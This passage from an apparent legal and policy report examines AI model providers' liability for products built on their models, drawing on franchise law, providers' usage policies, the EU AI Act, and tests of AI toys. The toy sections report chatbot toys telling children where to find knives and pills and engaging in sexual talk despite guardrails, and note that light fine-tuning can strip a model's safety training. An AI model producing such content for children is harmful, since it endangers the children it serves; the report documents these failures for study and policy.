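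Later federal rulings are also divided. *Franchisors in a Jam* (Emerson, 2022) describes two from 2020. A judge in New Hampshire let a sex-trafficking victim's suit against hotel franchisors proceed, while one in Maryland dismissed a claim over an assault at a franchised hotel because there was no evidence of actual or apparent agency. Emerson also reads a 2020 decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, as allowing vicarious liability whenever a seller's contracts set performance standards for independent marketers. If other courts extended that rule to integrators, almost any serious supervision would carry some risk of liability.

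### Who customers think they are dealing with

Emerson surveyed the public in 1992 (590 respondents), 2000 (890), 2008 (517) and 2016 (837), asking who made the products sold at familiar chains.

| Percentage who believed that | 1992 | 2000 | 2008 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's makes and distributes products such as its hamburgers for all its stores | 46.4 | 38.4 | 38.1 | 46.8 |
| Baskin-Robbins makes and distributes products such as its ice cream for all its stores | 43.1 | 52.4 | 47.4 | 57.9 |
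| Shell makes the petrol sold at a Shell station | 39.8 | 25.9 | 28.7 | 19.0 |
| Shell generally makes the other goods sold there | 15.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

A review of 250 franchise websites helps explain the confusion. Although 81.6% advertised the chance to buy a franchise, only 16.4% gave customers any information that distinguished franchised outlets from company-owned ones.

Some courts have presumed that the public understands franchising, and these results make that hard to presume. They do not show that customers chose a restaurant because of a mistaken belief, or whom customers would expect to pay for an injury. The Shell answers are the most interesting for AI because they show that people do not always assume that the owner of a famous name supplies the product sold under it. By 2016 three-quarters of respondents thought that petrol sold under Shell's sign came from another company.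 Answers about ice cream are therefore not a sound basis for guessing what a parent would infer from a model's name on a speaker.

Emerson uses this evidence to argue that franchisors should be liable more often on the basis of their trademarks, building on a proposal by the law professor Lynn LoPucki. Customers rarely know that a separate business runs the outlet, and they cannot inspect it or check whether it could pay a claim. The franchisor chose the franchisee and sets the standards. It can also inspect the outlet and watch online reviews for warning signs, and the fees it collects could fund this oversight. But Emerson warns that every franchisee uses the trademark, so making franchisors liable for everything done under it could end franchising. One compromise would limit liability to harm connected with the use of the trademark.

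Emerson also suggests a formula for the franchisor's share of damages. It subtracts the franchisees' total payments from the market value of the franchisor's intellectual property, then divides the result by those payments. With property worth $100 million and payments of $80 million, the share is 25%. Oddly, if the payments rose to $100 million, the franchisor would owe nothing, although it had earned more from the arrangement.

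Wolf and Schepler, lawyers who advise franchisors, argue that a franchisor sells uniformity and writes strict brand standards because it cannot manage hundreds of outlets itself. A typical franchisor sees an outlet's daily operations only during quality visits, one to four times a year, and the visitors are seldom equipped to assess safety thoroughly. Wolf and Schepler warn that if courts treated standards as proof of control, franchisors would raise their fees or stop franchising. They conclude that liability should depend on whether the franchisor had the legal right and practical ability to control the specific act that caused the harm.

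Both sides rely on the franchisor's ability to prevent harm but disagree about how much ability it has. Lee's fortnightly visits suggest that some franchisors see much more than the typical franchisor Wolf and Schepler describe. Wolf and Schepler's test still seems fairer when a provider has no practical way to discover a fault, such as a speaker that lights up at bedtime. Emerson's argument is most persuasive when customers bought the product because of the provider's name and the integrator has no money.

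### The homework helper under three arrangements

Suppose a child talks to the homework helper about self-harm. The model answers badly, the app sends no alert to the parents, and the child is seriously hurt. The ten-person company cannot pay, so the family sues the provider. The provider might have published a usage policy that requires children's products to handle such conversations safely. It might have inserted a compulsory safety prompt, written by its own staff, into every request. Or it might have tested and approved every release of the product. The table gives the likely result of a vicarious liability claim in each case.

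| Arrangement | General control of the business | Control of the aspect that did the harm | Apparent agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published usage policy | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Depends on the branding |
| Compulsory safety prompt | Unlikely | Plausible for the bad answer, unlikely for the missing alert | Depends on the branding |
| Approval of every release | Unlikely, but closer | Plausible for both | Stronger if the provider lets the company advertise the approval |

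A usage policy gives the provider less control than Arby's had over its franchisee, and Arby's won its case. The safety prompt, by contrast, operates in every conversation and governs how the speaker responds to a child in distress, so the provider could hardly deny day-to-day control over those responses. But the prompt gives the provider no control over the company's failure to build an alert into its app.

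Approving releases would give the provider a veto over the alert as well. The provider could argue that approving a version is different from operating it later, though this becomes less convincing if the company updates its product every week. The provider would still have far less than general control over the company. In a 1967 California case about Arthur Murray dance studios, the franchisor controlled the employment of staff, the choice of premises, minimum prices and refunds. The homework company would still make all of those decisions.

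Whether a claim of apparent agency succeeds depends on what the provider told the public. The claimant has to show that the provider made or permitted a representation, and usually that somebody justifiably relied on it. "Runs on Claude" sounds like the name of a component. A parent who read it might be in the position of the spinal patient, whose claim required a belief that the center itself provided the care. "Tested and approved by Anthropic" would support the claim much better, and a speaker that names no model would hardly support it.

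The family would also have to show that the company acted on the provider's behalf. The company is the provider's customer, and it designs and sells its own product. A franchisee also runs its own business, but it sells the franchisor's burgers under the franchisor's sign. Vicarious liability is therefore less likely under all three arrangements than in a franchise, especially if the product doesn't carry the provider's name.

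### A franchisor does not cook the food

The Arby's decision rests on the assumption that the franchisor is absent from the daily work. A provider is similarly absent from the alert, the advertising and the bedtime light, but under API access its model generates every reply at the moment the child asks, often on the provider's own servers. It is as if McDonald's cooked each burger on request in a central kitchen, while the restaurant wrote the order, checked the food and served it.

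The provider can also filter any reply before it leaves the server. In a 1992 California case, parents sued 7-Eleven's franchisor after their son died from smoking clove cigarettes that a franchised shop had allegedly sold. The franchisor won partly because it had no power to block the sale. Although no employee reads each of the model's replies, a filter that checks them all is a more constant form of control than an area leader's visits.

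When an answer is dangerous, the central question is often whether the provider's own product was defective or the provider was careless. Either claim would be one of direct liability, so the family would not need to prove that the company was the provider's agent. The company's share of responsibility also matters, because its system prompt may have caused the answer or its filter may have missed it.

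The comparison with cooking gets weaker as the provider gives up control over running the model. A reseller that runs the model controls its operation, although the provider still designed the model. With an open-weight model, the provider hands over the model itself and has no say in its daily operation, and an integrator may have changed the model through further training.

### When an API contract could be a franchise

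A provider that controls its integrators closely might also become a franchisor in the regulatory sense. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires franchisors to give a buyer a detailed disclosure document at least 14 days before the buyer signs a binding agreement or pays. It defines a franchise by three elements: association with the franchisor's trademark, a required payment, and significant control over, or assistance with, the buyer's method of operation. Law360's *Vicarious Liability* (2012) points out that control is also the key test for vicarious liability. But meeting the FTC's definition does not settle that liability, because the FTC rule protects the person buying the franchise and does not decide who pays an injured customer.

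If a provider requires a homework helper to carry its badge, a prominent badge might satisfy the trademark element, though one on an about page is less likely to. An ordinary usage policy probably isn't significant control over how a business operates, but approving every release, training the company's staff and inspecting its records might be. Emerson notes that courts have treated a large body of mandatory standards, or a right to audit a franchisee's books, as potentially sufficient. Calling the contract something else would not settle the matter. In a 2017 New York case about walk-in bathtubs, the court found a franchise even though the parties had agreed that there was none.

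The payment element is less clear. The company has to pay for access, but the FTC does not count payments for reasonable amounts of inventory bought at genuine wholesale prices for resale. A provider could compare tokens to inventory, though the company uses them up in running a service rather than reselling them. The FTC also exempts arrangements where required payments stay below a few hundred dollars until six months after the business opens. At the $54,000 a year estimated earlier, the homework company would pay $27,000 in its first six months. Other exemptions cover some large, established buyers, and some experienced businesses that expect the new line to supply no more than a fifth of their sales.

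Most API contracts would therefore fall outside the federal definition because they involve too little control, too little branding or both. A branded programme with close supervision could fall inside it, and the waiting period would be very awkward for a service that developers now join in minutes. State law can be stricter. In New York, according to a court quoted by Emerson, a fee combined with either a marketing plan or a licence is enough to create a franchise. A provider that made its badge compulsory could meet that definition even if it never inspected anything. State disclosure duties may also apply to arrangements that are exempt from the federal rule.

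### The argument for not looking

A provider's lawyer might argue against any supervision. Control brings liability, and if an inspection reveals a danger, the provider looks worse in court for having known about it. A provider that publishes rules but never checks whether developers follow them avoids both problems.

The claim about control is too broad. Under the Wisconsin Supreme Court's test, standards, inspections and a right to end the contract do not amount to daily control. Compulsory measures are riskier than recommended ones. When a worker was raped at a franchised Dunkin' Donuts, a federal court in New York distinguished between recommending security measures and requiring them, and the franchisor won. Wolf and Schepler therefore suggest that manuals might describe some of their contents as "suggestions, not requirements". That could help a provider in an injury case, but the Freecycle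 Network lost its trademark partly because its guidelines were voluntary. Voluntary guidelines might also leave a children's speaker without a parental alert.

Knowledge increases the risk mainly for a provider that fails to act on it. Emerson mentions claims against franchisors that kept a financially troubled franchisee in business until it closed and left its customers with nothing. Similarly, an inspection report about the missing alert would be damaging if the provider had filed it and done nothing. A provider that never inspects will still receive complaints, press enquiries and automated warnings, just as Domino's heard from Patterson's father through a line meant for complaints about food.

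Declining to supervise does not remove the liability either. The California Supreme Court said that a franchisor with general control over the relevant operations "cannot escape liability" merely because it declined to set a policy. Courts also consider the right to control, even when it is not used, and a provider that reserves broad powers in its terms already has that right. The provider may also face a direct claim over the model's own answers, even if it has never heard of the integrator.

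The argument is weak as an account of the law but better as an account of what cautious companies do. Domino's expected franchisees who asked for help with personnel problems to resolve them alone or hire a lawyer. Wolf and Schepler advise franchisors to stay as far as they can from franchisees' employment practices, and Emerson concludes that the present law encourages franchisors to monitor less. These sources are evidence of advice and incentives, but none measures how much monitoring franchisors have given up.

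A simple calculation shows when the incentive would matter. Let *p* be the chance that a product causes serious harm, *q* the chance that a court then makes the provider pay, and *L* the amount. The provider's expected liability is *p* × *q* × *L*. Suppose that *L* is $10 million and that without supervision *p* is 2% and *q* is 10%, so the expected liability is $20,000. If supervision cuts *p* to 0.5% but raises *q* to 30%, expected liability falls to $15,000. If supervision only cuts *p* to 1% and still raises *q* to 30%, expected liability rises to $30,000. The provider would then save money by not supervising, even though supervision would halve the risk to children. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of supervision and the damage to a company's reputation when a child is injured. Legislators could remove the conflict by preventing good supervision from raising *q*.

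### A safe harbour for good-faith supervision

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. A safe harbour for providers could prevent courts from using good-faith efforts to set safety standards, inspect products and require corrections as evidence of control when they decide vicarious liability. Congress passed a comparable rule for websites in 1996, protecting services that remove objectionable material in good faith, after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' messages partly because it moderated them.

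The Wisconsin test already gives much of this protection, so a statute would matter most where courts apply a broader test or where the provider requires a specific safety measure. The compulsory safety prompt is the clearest example. A provider should not be worse off for requiring it than for recommending it.

The protection should not extend to the provider's own faults. If its model gives a child dangerous advice, or its staff learn of a serious defect and ignore it, a record of inspections should not defeat the family's claim. Otherwise a provider could avoid liability for its own faults just by completing a checklist. Legislators could limit protection to providers that set a written standard, check products in proportion to the danger, and respond promptly to serious findings. Courts would still have to judge whether a provider acted in good faith, but they could use records made before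 the injury.

The strongest objection to a safe harbour is that some injured people would lose their only solvent defendant, as Patterson might have done after Poff's apparent bankruptcy. Requiring insurance could partly answer this. Arby's required its franchisee to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance, and a safe harbour could likewise apply only when the integrator is adequately insured. The provider would keep its incentive to supervise, and the family would not have to rely on a ten-person company's own money for compensation.

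## What providers and the law require of integrators

Most rules in providers' usage policies prohibit something, such as malware or sexual content. A few are positive standards, which require the integrator to add something to its product, such as a notice that the user is talking to an AI. A provider that wants children's products to alert parents needs a positive standard.

### Four providers' rules

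The main documents are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and Meta's acceptable use policy for its open-weight Llama 4 models (April 2025). OpenAI's current version took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents. Developers who use Gemini must also follow Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

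| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products for minors | Allowed, with bans on listed kinds of harmful content | Allowed if the product follows separate guidelines | Forbidden | Allowed, with age checks where the law requires them |
| High-stakes advice | Needs "appropriate involvement" of a licensed professional if the advice requires a licence | A qualified person must review it before anyone receives it | No medical advice; human supervision of harmful automated decisions | No unlicensed practice of a profession |
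| Telling people they are talking to AI | No general duty, but no deceit or impersonation | Required in each session or in the product's interface | No general duty, but no deceptive claim that a human made the content | No general duty, but no claim that a human made the output |
| Who builds the safeguards | The integrator, with tools and guidance from OpenAI | The integrator, with a safety prompt if Anthropic supplies one | The integrator, which chooses the safety settings | The integrator |

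OpenAI would allow the homework helper. Its policy forbids customers to expose minors to graphic content, promote unhealthy dieting or dangerous challenges to them, shame their bodies, or offer them sexual or violent roleplay. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the latest changes as clarifying its protections for children and teenagers. The policy also bans academic dishonesty, so the company has a good reason to keep instructing the model to explain the method before the answer. But the policy does not require an age check, parental controls or an alert.

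The company would have had more trouble with a clause in OpenAI's business terms, at least in their 2023 form. It barred customers from sending OpenAI personal information about children under 13, and from letting minors use the service without a parent's consent. If OpenAI still applies that clause, the company would have to remove names, schools and similar details from what an eight-year-old says before sending the text to OpenAI, which is hard to do reliably.

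In March 2026 OpenAI also released optional safety policies that developers can put into prompts to protect teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists the subjects of the first release, which included harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay but had no separate policy on self-harm. OpenAI described the policies as a starting point, and they were not meant for children as young as eight.

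Anthropic specifies more of what a product must do. Its usage policy requires products that serve minors to follow separate guidelines, which list age verification, content filtering, monitoring and reporting mechanisms, and advice for children on using the product safely. The homework company would also have to obey child-privacy law, state publicly that it does so, and tell children that they are talking to an AI.

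It is unclear how binding this list is. The usage policy uses "must", but the guidelines mostly use "should" and list measures that an integrator's safeguards "may include". If an organisation has a high rate of violations and has not adopted the measures, Anthropic may ask it to do so and may suspend it if it refuses. An integrator could read this as permission to wait until Anthropic complains. The guidelines are still firmer than the ones that did not save the Freecycle Network's trademark, because Anthropic also promises periodic audits. A parental alert would fit under "monitoring and reporting mechanisms", but the phrase does not specify whom the product should alert, about what, or how quickly.

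Under the guidelines, Anthropic may also provide a child-safety system prompt, which organisations serving minors should use. Such a prompt would be close to the compulsory safety prompt that made vicarious liability for a bad answer plausible, and lawyers could dispute whether "should" makes it compulsory.

Google forbids developers to use the Gemini API in products that are directed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them. The company building the homework helper therefore could not use this API. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) already had the same wording. The ban saves Google from deciding what a good children's product looks like, but it is very broad, because teenagers are likely to use many ordinary apps. It also gives developers who ignore it no standard to follow. Integrators that use Google Cloud directly have a different contract, so these terms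 do not determine what they may build.

Meta's policy bans the exploitation of children but leaves the design of a homework speaker almost entirely to the company that makes it. Meta does not license its Llama 4 models, which are multimodal, to companies based in the European Union (EU).

### When the child changes the subject

The homework helper is not supposed to give medical advice, but a nine-year-old might ask it whether feeling sad all the time means they are ill. Anthropic has the most precise rule for this case, which requires that a qualified person review any assessment of an individual's mental health before that individual receives it, and that the individual know AI was involved. General information about how a condition works is exempt. Nobody can review a spoken reply before the child hears it, so in practice the company must limit the speaker to general information and have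 it send the child to an adult for anything more.

OpenAI forbids integrators to offer tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but doesn't define appropriate involvement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Google bars medical advice altogether. A speaker that told the child they had depression would go against all of these rules. The rules are much less useful to the company for writing a good reply, which might ask whether the child is safe and suggest talking to a trusted adult.

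A speaker that never said it was an AI would break Anthropic's disclosure rule, but it would probably satisfy Google and Meta, which forbid false claims that a human made the content. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation in general, and it requires customers who create a synthetic voice with its Prompt-to-Voice tool to disclose clearly that the speech is AI-generated. Under OpenAI's rules, whether the speaker company must tell children that the voice is AI-generated could therefore depend on which voice software it chose.

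Anthropic's disclosure rule is also the easiest to check. Anyone who buys the speaker can turn it on and listen, whereas checking a rule about appropriate professional involvement requires asking the company how it works. A provider that plans to supervise many products has a reason to write more rules that are easy to check, such as "The speaker must notify a parent within five minutes if a child mentions suicide."

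### Leaving the safeguards to the integrator

All four companies make the integrator responsible for the safeguards in its product. Anthropic reasons that organisations serving minors are "best situated" to understand how their users behave. This is true of the homework company in many respects, since it can test the speaker with children and controls the app. Google makes integrators responsible for choosing the "necessary and appropriate" safety settings. Under its 2024 terms, they were to lower the settings only if necessary, so the current wording leaves more to the integrator's judgement. Google may still review applications with less restrictive settings.

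Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some software suppliers in the United States passed risk management on to end users who had little practical control. They argue that the provider can handle some risks better in the model itself, but that others appear only once an integrator connects the model to particular tools and uses it in a particular setting.

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) criticizes such policies more sharply because they can also put responsibility on the end user. It is fair to blame someone who asks for self-harm content in order to spread it online, but not a vulnerable person seeking to hurt themselves. Anthropic's current policy, for example, applies to the end users of products built on Claude and prohibits "soliciting methods" of self-harm. Under a literal reading, a distressed child who asked the speaker for such methods would be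 breaking the rules. The sensible response would be to help the child and examine the product, but a policy written for everyone does not distinguish the child from someone who wants to spread the content.

### From product rules to universal rules

According to its policy's change log, OpenAI sorted applications into categories in June 2022 and set requirements for each. That October it moved to an "outcomes-based approach" and stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. In October 2025 it adopted a single set of policies for all its products and services. A single set of rules is much easier to apply to a very large number of customers.

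Meanwhile, providers came to prohibit many uses. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's contained 46, and Meta's Llama 2 policy contained 44. The shortest policy, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, contained six. Misinformation appeared in 26 policies and harm to children in 21. Klyman took this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. Only eight policies restricted medical advice. These counts are only a rough guide to strictness, because all 30 policies also banned illegal content in general.

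This variety makes enforcement harder for resellers. Amazon's cloud service then offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 restrictions. Amazon would have had to enforce several different policies, or apply the strictest rule on every subject to every model. Klyman found little evidence that resellers had built the tools to enforce each developer's policy. OpenAI has since begun to address this by requiring intermediaries, from 20 November 2026, to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. The requirement does not cover businesses that only build a model into an application, so it helps OpenAI identify its resellers but not businesses like the homework company.

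Klyman notes that open-weight developers may not be able to enforce their licences, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights at all. Most businesses probably comply anyway, because their lawyers dislike legal risk and they don't want to generate the prohibited content. This suggests that written rules do some good even without enforcement, though perhaps less with careless companies, which may never read them.

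Klyman found that developers seldom disclosed how they enforced their policies, so outsiders can rarely tell how much enforcement there is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest measure of such disclosure, scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The 2024 average was higher partly because several companies had newly explained how their usage policies work and how they enforce them.

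IBM scored 95 in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were among seven mid-scoring companies that averaged 36. Meta had lost 29 points in a year, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the overall fall, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to share.

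The totals cover many subjects besides usage policies, so a low total does not prove secrecy about enforcement. But companies disclosed less about the use and effects of their models after release than about most other subjects. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens after release, including their usage policies. This is consistent with regulation encouraging disclosure, though companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

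### What the EU AI Act passes down the chain

The EU's AI Act gives integrators some rights against providers. Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to businesses that intend to build AI systems on it. The documentation must let these businesses understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be built into, the usage policy, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and information about the training data. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these duties have applied since August 2025.

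The homework company would learn from this documentation how much text the model accepts and which uses the provider forbids. It might learn little about how the model replies to a distressed nine-year-old, because Annex XII does not specifically call for such test results. If the provider withheld the required documentation, the company could complain under Article 89 to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. A parent who thought the speaker itself broke the Act could complain to a national authority under Article 85.

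Article 53 requires providers to give integrators information, but does not require them to ask what integrators have built. Klyman observed that the Act makes providers disclose their usage policies but not enforce them. China's rules on generative AI, adopted in July 2023, go further and require providers to act against illegal use by issuing warnings, limiting functions or suspending service.

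Article 25 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which are either part of certain regulated products or intended for sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a place at a school. The Act calls the firm responsible for the finished system its "provider". A business takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A business that supplies a component for a high-risk system, including a general-purpose model, must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs.

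The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment, expanded the duty to cooperate when a system's purpose changes. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the original supplier must now provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Suppliers are exempt if they have "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use, which gives them a reason to add more prohibitions to their terms. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a line in the terms of service would not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the supplier's other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

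The homework helper is probably not high-risk when used at home, unless it counts as a toy that needs outside safety certification. It would be high-risk if a school used it to evaluate pupils' work and decide what they should study next, because the Act lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. The company would then have to maintain a continuous process for managing risk and make the product appropriately accurate and robust. These positive standards would apply to the company rather than the model's provider.

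The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as toys. Article 50 already requires makers of systems that talk to people to ensure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The homework company therefore has to disclose this in Europe, whichever model it rents.

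### When an integrator becomes a model provider

An integrator that retrains a model may become a model provider itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a business that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it can limit its documentation to what it changed.

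If the Kimi base model accounts for a quarter of the total computing power used to train Cursor's Composer 2, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base model's, or about nine times the threshold. Cursor would therefore probably count as a model provider in Europe. The homework company only writes a system prompt, which involves no training, so it would remain an integrator.

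A measure of computing power is easy to apply but an imperfect guide to danger. Williams and colleagues cite research in which modest further training removed a model's safety features. Such training could take far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines would then give the integrator no duties as a model provider, even though it had removed the original provider's safety features.

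### No general duty to supervise finished products

None of these provisions requires providers to supervise the finished products built on their models. The closest are the duties for the most capable models, those with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, providers following the code test a model as part of larger systems with tools, monitor it after release, and collect incident reports and user feedback. They must restrict or withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable.

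This could lead a provider to examine some products, but only for very large-scale harm. The code names four risks that every such provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A hugely popular companion app might raise the risk of harmful manipulation, but a homework speaker without a parental alert almost certainly would not raise any of the four.

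The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Act's prohibitions cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so they bind both the business that offers such an app and those who use it under their own authority. However, the Act exempts purely personal use from a user's duties. The prohibitions also bind a model provider that offers its own system, such as an image generator, but supplying the model behind somebody else's app does not by itself make it the app's provider. It would still have good reason to end the app's access, since such apps also break its usage policy.

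### Regulating integrators directly

Legislators could place more duties on integrators themselves. Williams and colleagues consider this for businesses that modify a foundation model through further training, scaffolding (software that gives the model tools or guides it through a task) or other means. They leave out businesses that use a model as it is. The homework company is a borderline case because it wraps the model in software but doesn't change the model itself.

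The argument for direct regulation is that modifying a model can add dangerous capabilities or remove safeguards, sometimes by accident. For example, a provider may train its model to refuse requests for help acquiring chemical weapons, and another developer may override that training. Rules that bind only the original provider would then not cover the developer who created the danger. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could require some modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities and report risks and incidents.

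However, modifiers are numerous, varied and spread around the world, so a single set of rules would suit few of them, and compliance costs burden small firms most. Under this option, providers would still have to give modifiers access for testing and the information about the model they need to comply, but a public authority would do much of the checking.

A second option is to make providers responsible for the risks of modification. The law could require them to build in safeguards and restrict what others may change. Providers are fewer than integrators and generally have more money and expertise. But they would still miss some risks, and they might forbid useful modifications to protect themselves, as Google perhaps does with its ban on products for minors. If a provider's measures failed, the regulator might have no power to act against the integrator. This option gives providers the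 most to do and comes closest to a legal duty to supervise.

Governments could also clarify how existing liability law applies, or issue voluntary guidance, instead of passing new rules for modifiers. That would keep regulation narrow but might not reduce the risks enough. Providers' contracts would then remain the main source of rules, and those rules differ across the four policies above.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, some duties on providers whenever legislators regulate them, and targeted duties on modifiers if modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This seems right for the dangers they have in mind, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, where an integrator's product matters mainly for how it changes the model's capabilities.

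For ordinary consumer products, the case for regulating integrators directly is stronger than their analysis suggests. The number of businesses is less of an obstacle, because product-safety law already binds every toy maker without an inspector visiting each one. The homework company writes the claims on the box and decides whether the app has an alert. If the law required the alert, the company could not avoid adding one by switching to a less demanding provider or downloading an open-weight model that no provider can supervise. Providers would still be responsible for how their models respond to a child in distress, and for what they themselves do when they learn that a product is breaking the law.

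## Screening integrators and monitoring their use

A provider can enforce its rules only against integrators it can identify. When integrators apply for access, the provider can ask who they are and what they plan to build. Later it can examine their traffic and respond to complaints about their products. AI toys have been a public test of these checks since late 2025.

### The Kumma bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, covered AI toys for the first time in its annual toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group tested four toys marketed for children aged 3 to 12. Three relied at least partly on a version of ChatGPT, according to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider.

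The most alarming toy was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The law firm FKKS notes that it told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It also explained step by step how to light a match. Futurism reports that it talked about bondage and teacher-student roleplay. PIRG, quoted in FlowingData (2025), wrote that one toy kept "introducing new ideas we had not brought up" in sexual conversations. Some toymakers had installed guardrails, which are filters and instructions meant to keep conversations suitable for children, but PIRG found that these could fail completely.

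OpenAI, whose model powered the bear, suspended FoloToy within days for violating its policies (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and, according to The National (2025), made changes after an internal safety audit. Kumma was back on sale by 12 December, when *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) covered PIRG's next round of tests.

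In March 2026 PIRG noticed that FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* gives three possible explanations. FoloToy's claim could be false, it could have opened a new account under another name, or it could be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the third case the toy would use an OpenAI model, but the advertisement would still be false because GPT-5.1 is not open-weight. FoloToy might also have bought access from a reseller, which at that time did not need OpenAI's approval to sell it. OpenAI did not clarify the matter, so all four explanations remain possible.

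The bear did improve. When PIRG retested it for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Suspension and bad publicity may have pushed FoloToy to fix its product, whether or not the company ever lost access to OpenAI's models.

### The Alilo bunny

In December 2025 PIRG reported similar problems with the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children of three and up. Its maker claimed it ran on the "mini" version of an OpenAI model. This time OpenAI could not find the customer. According to Harding, the company told reporters that it saw no API activity from Alilo's domain and was investigating.

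A search by domain finds a toymaker's account only if the company signed up under its own web address. Alilo might have hired a contractor who wrote the software and held the account in its own name, used a reseller, or made a false claim about the model. OpenAI could not tell which from a missing domain.

A provider in this position could buy the toy, say something odd to it, such as "my purple umbrella teaches geography to nine walruses", and then search its own incoming requests for those words. The test would take about an afternoon, and a match would identify the account. If there was no match, the toy might use another provider's model, or its traffic might go through a reseller or a customer whose text the provider cannot search.

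Alilo said in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later, Alilo's bunny again gave PIRG's testers sexually explicit answers and told them where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags. According to Daily Voice, PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient".

### Signing up as a toymaker

PIRG then tried to get developer access from five model providers, as R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich describe in *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys* (March 2026). It used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

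Cross and Erlich built a chatbot that simulated a children's teddy bear on each of three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten NBC News story published by NBC News Clone, identifies the three as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Cross and Erlich also searched for toys on sale that named a model.

| Provider | Asked about the product at sign-up | PIRG built a simulated bear | Toys that claimed to use its models |
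|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | More than 20 |
| Google | No | Yes | At least 5 |
| Meta | No | No | None reported |
| xAI | No | No | Some, number not reported |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Some, number not reported |

The last column shows PIRG's count of advertising claims, some of which are doubtful. A few sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, and others claimed to use both OpenAI and Google. Some press coverage treated the column as a count of toys that actually ran on these models.

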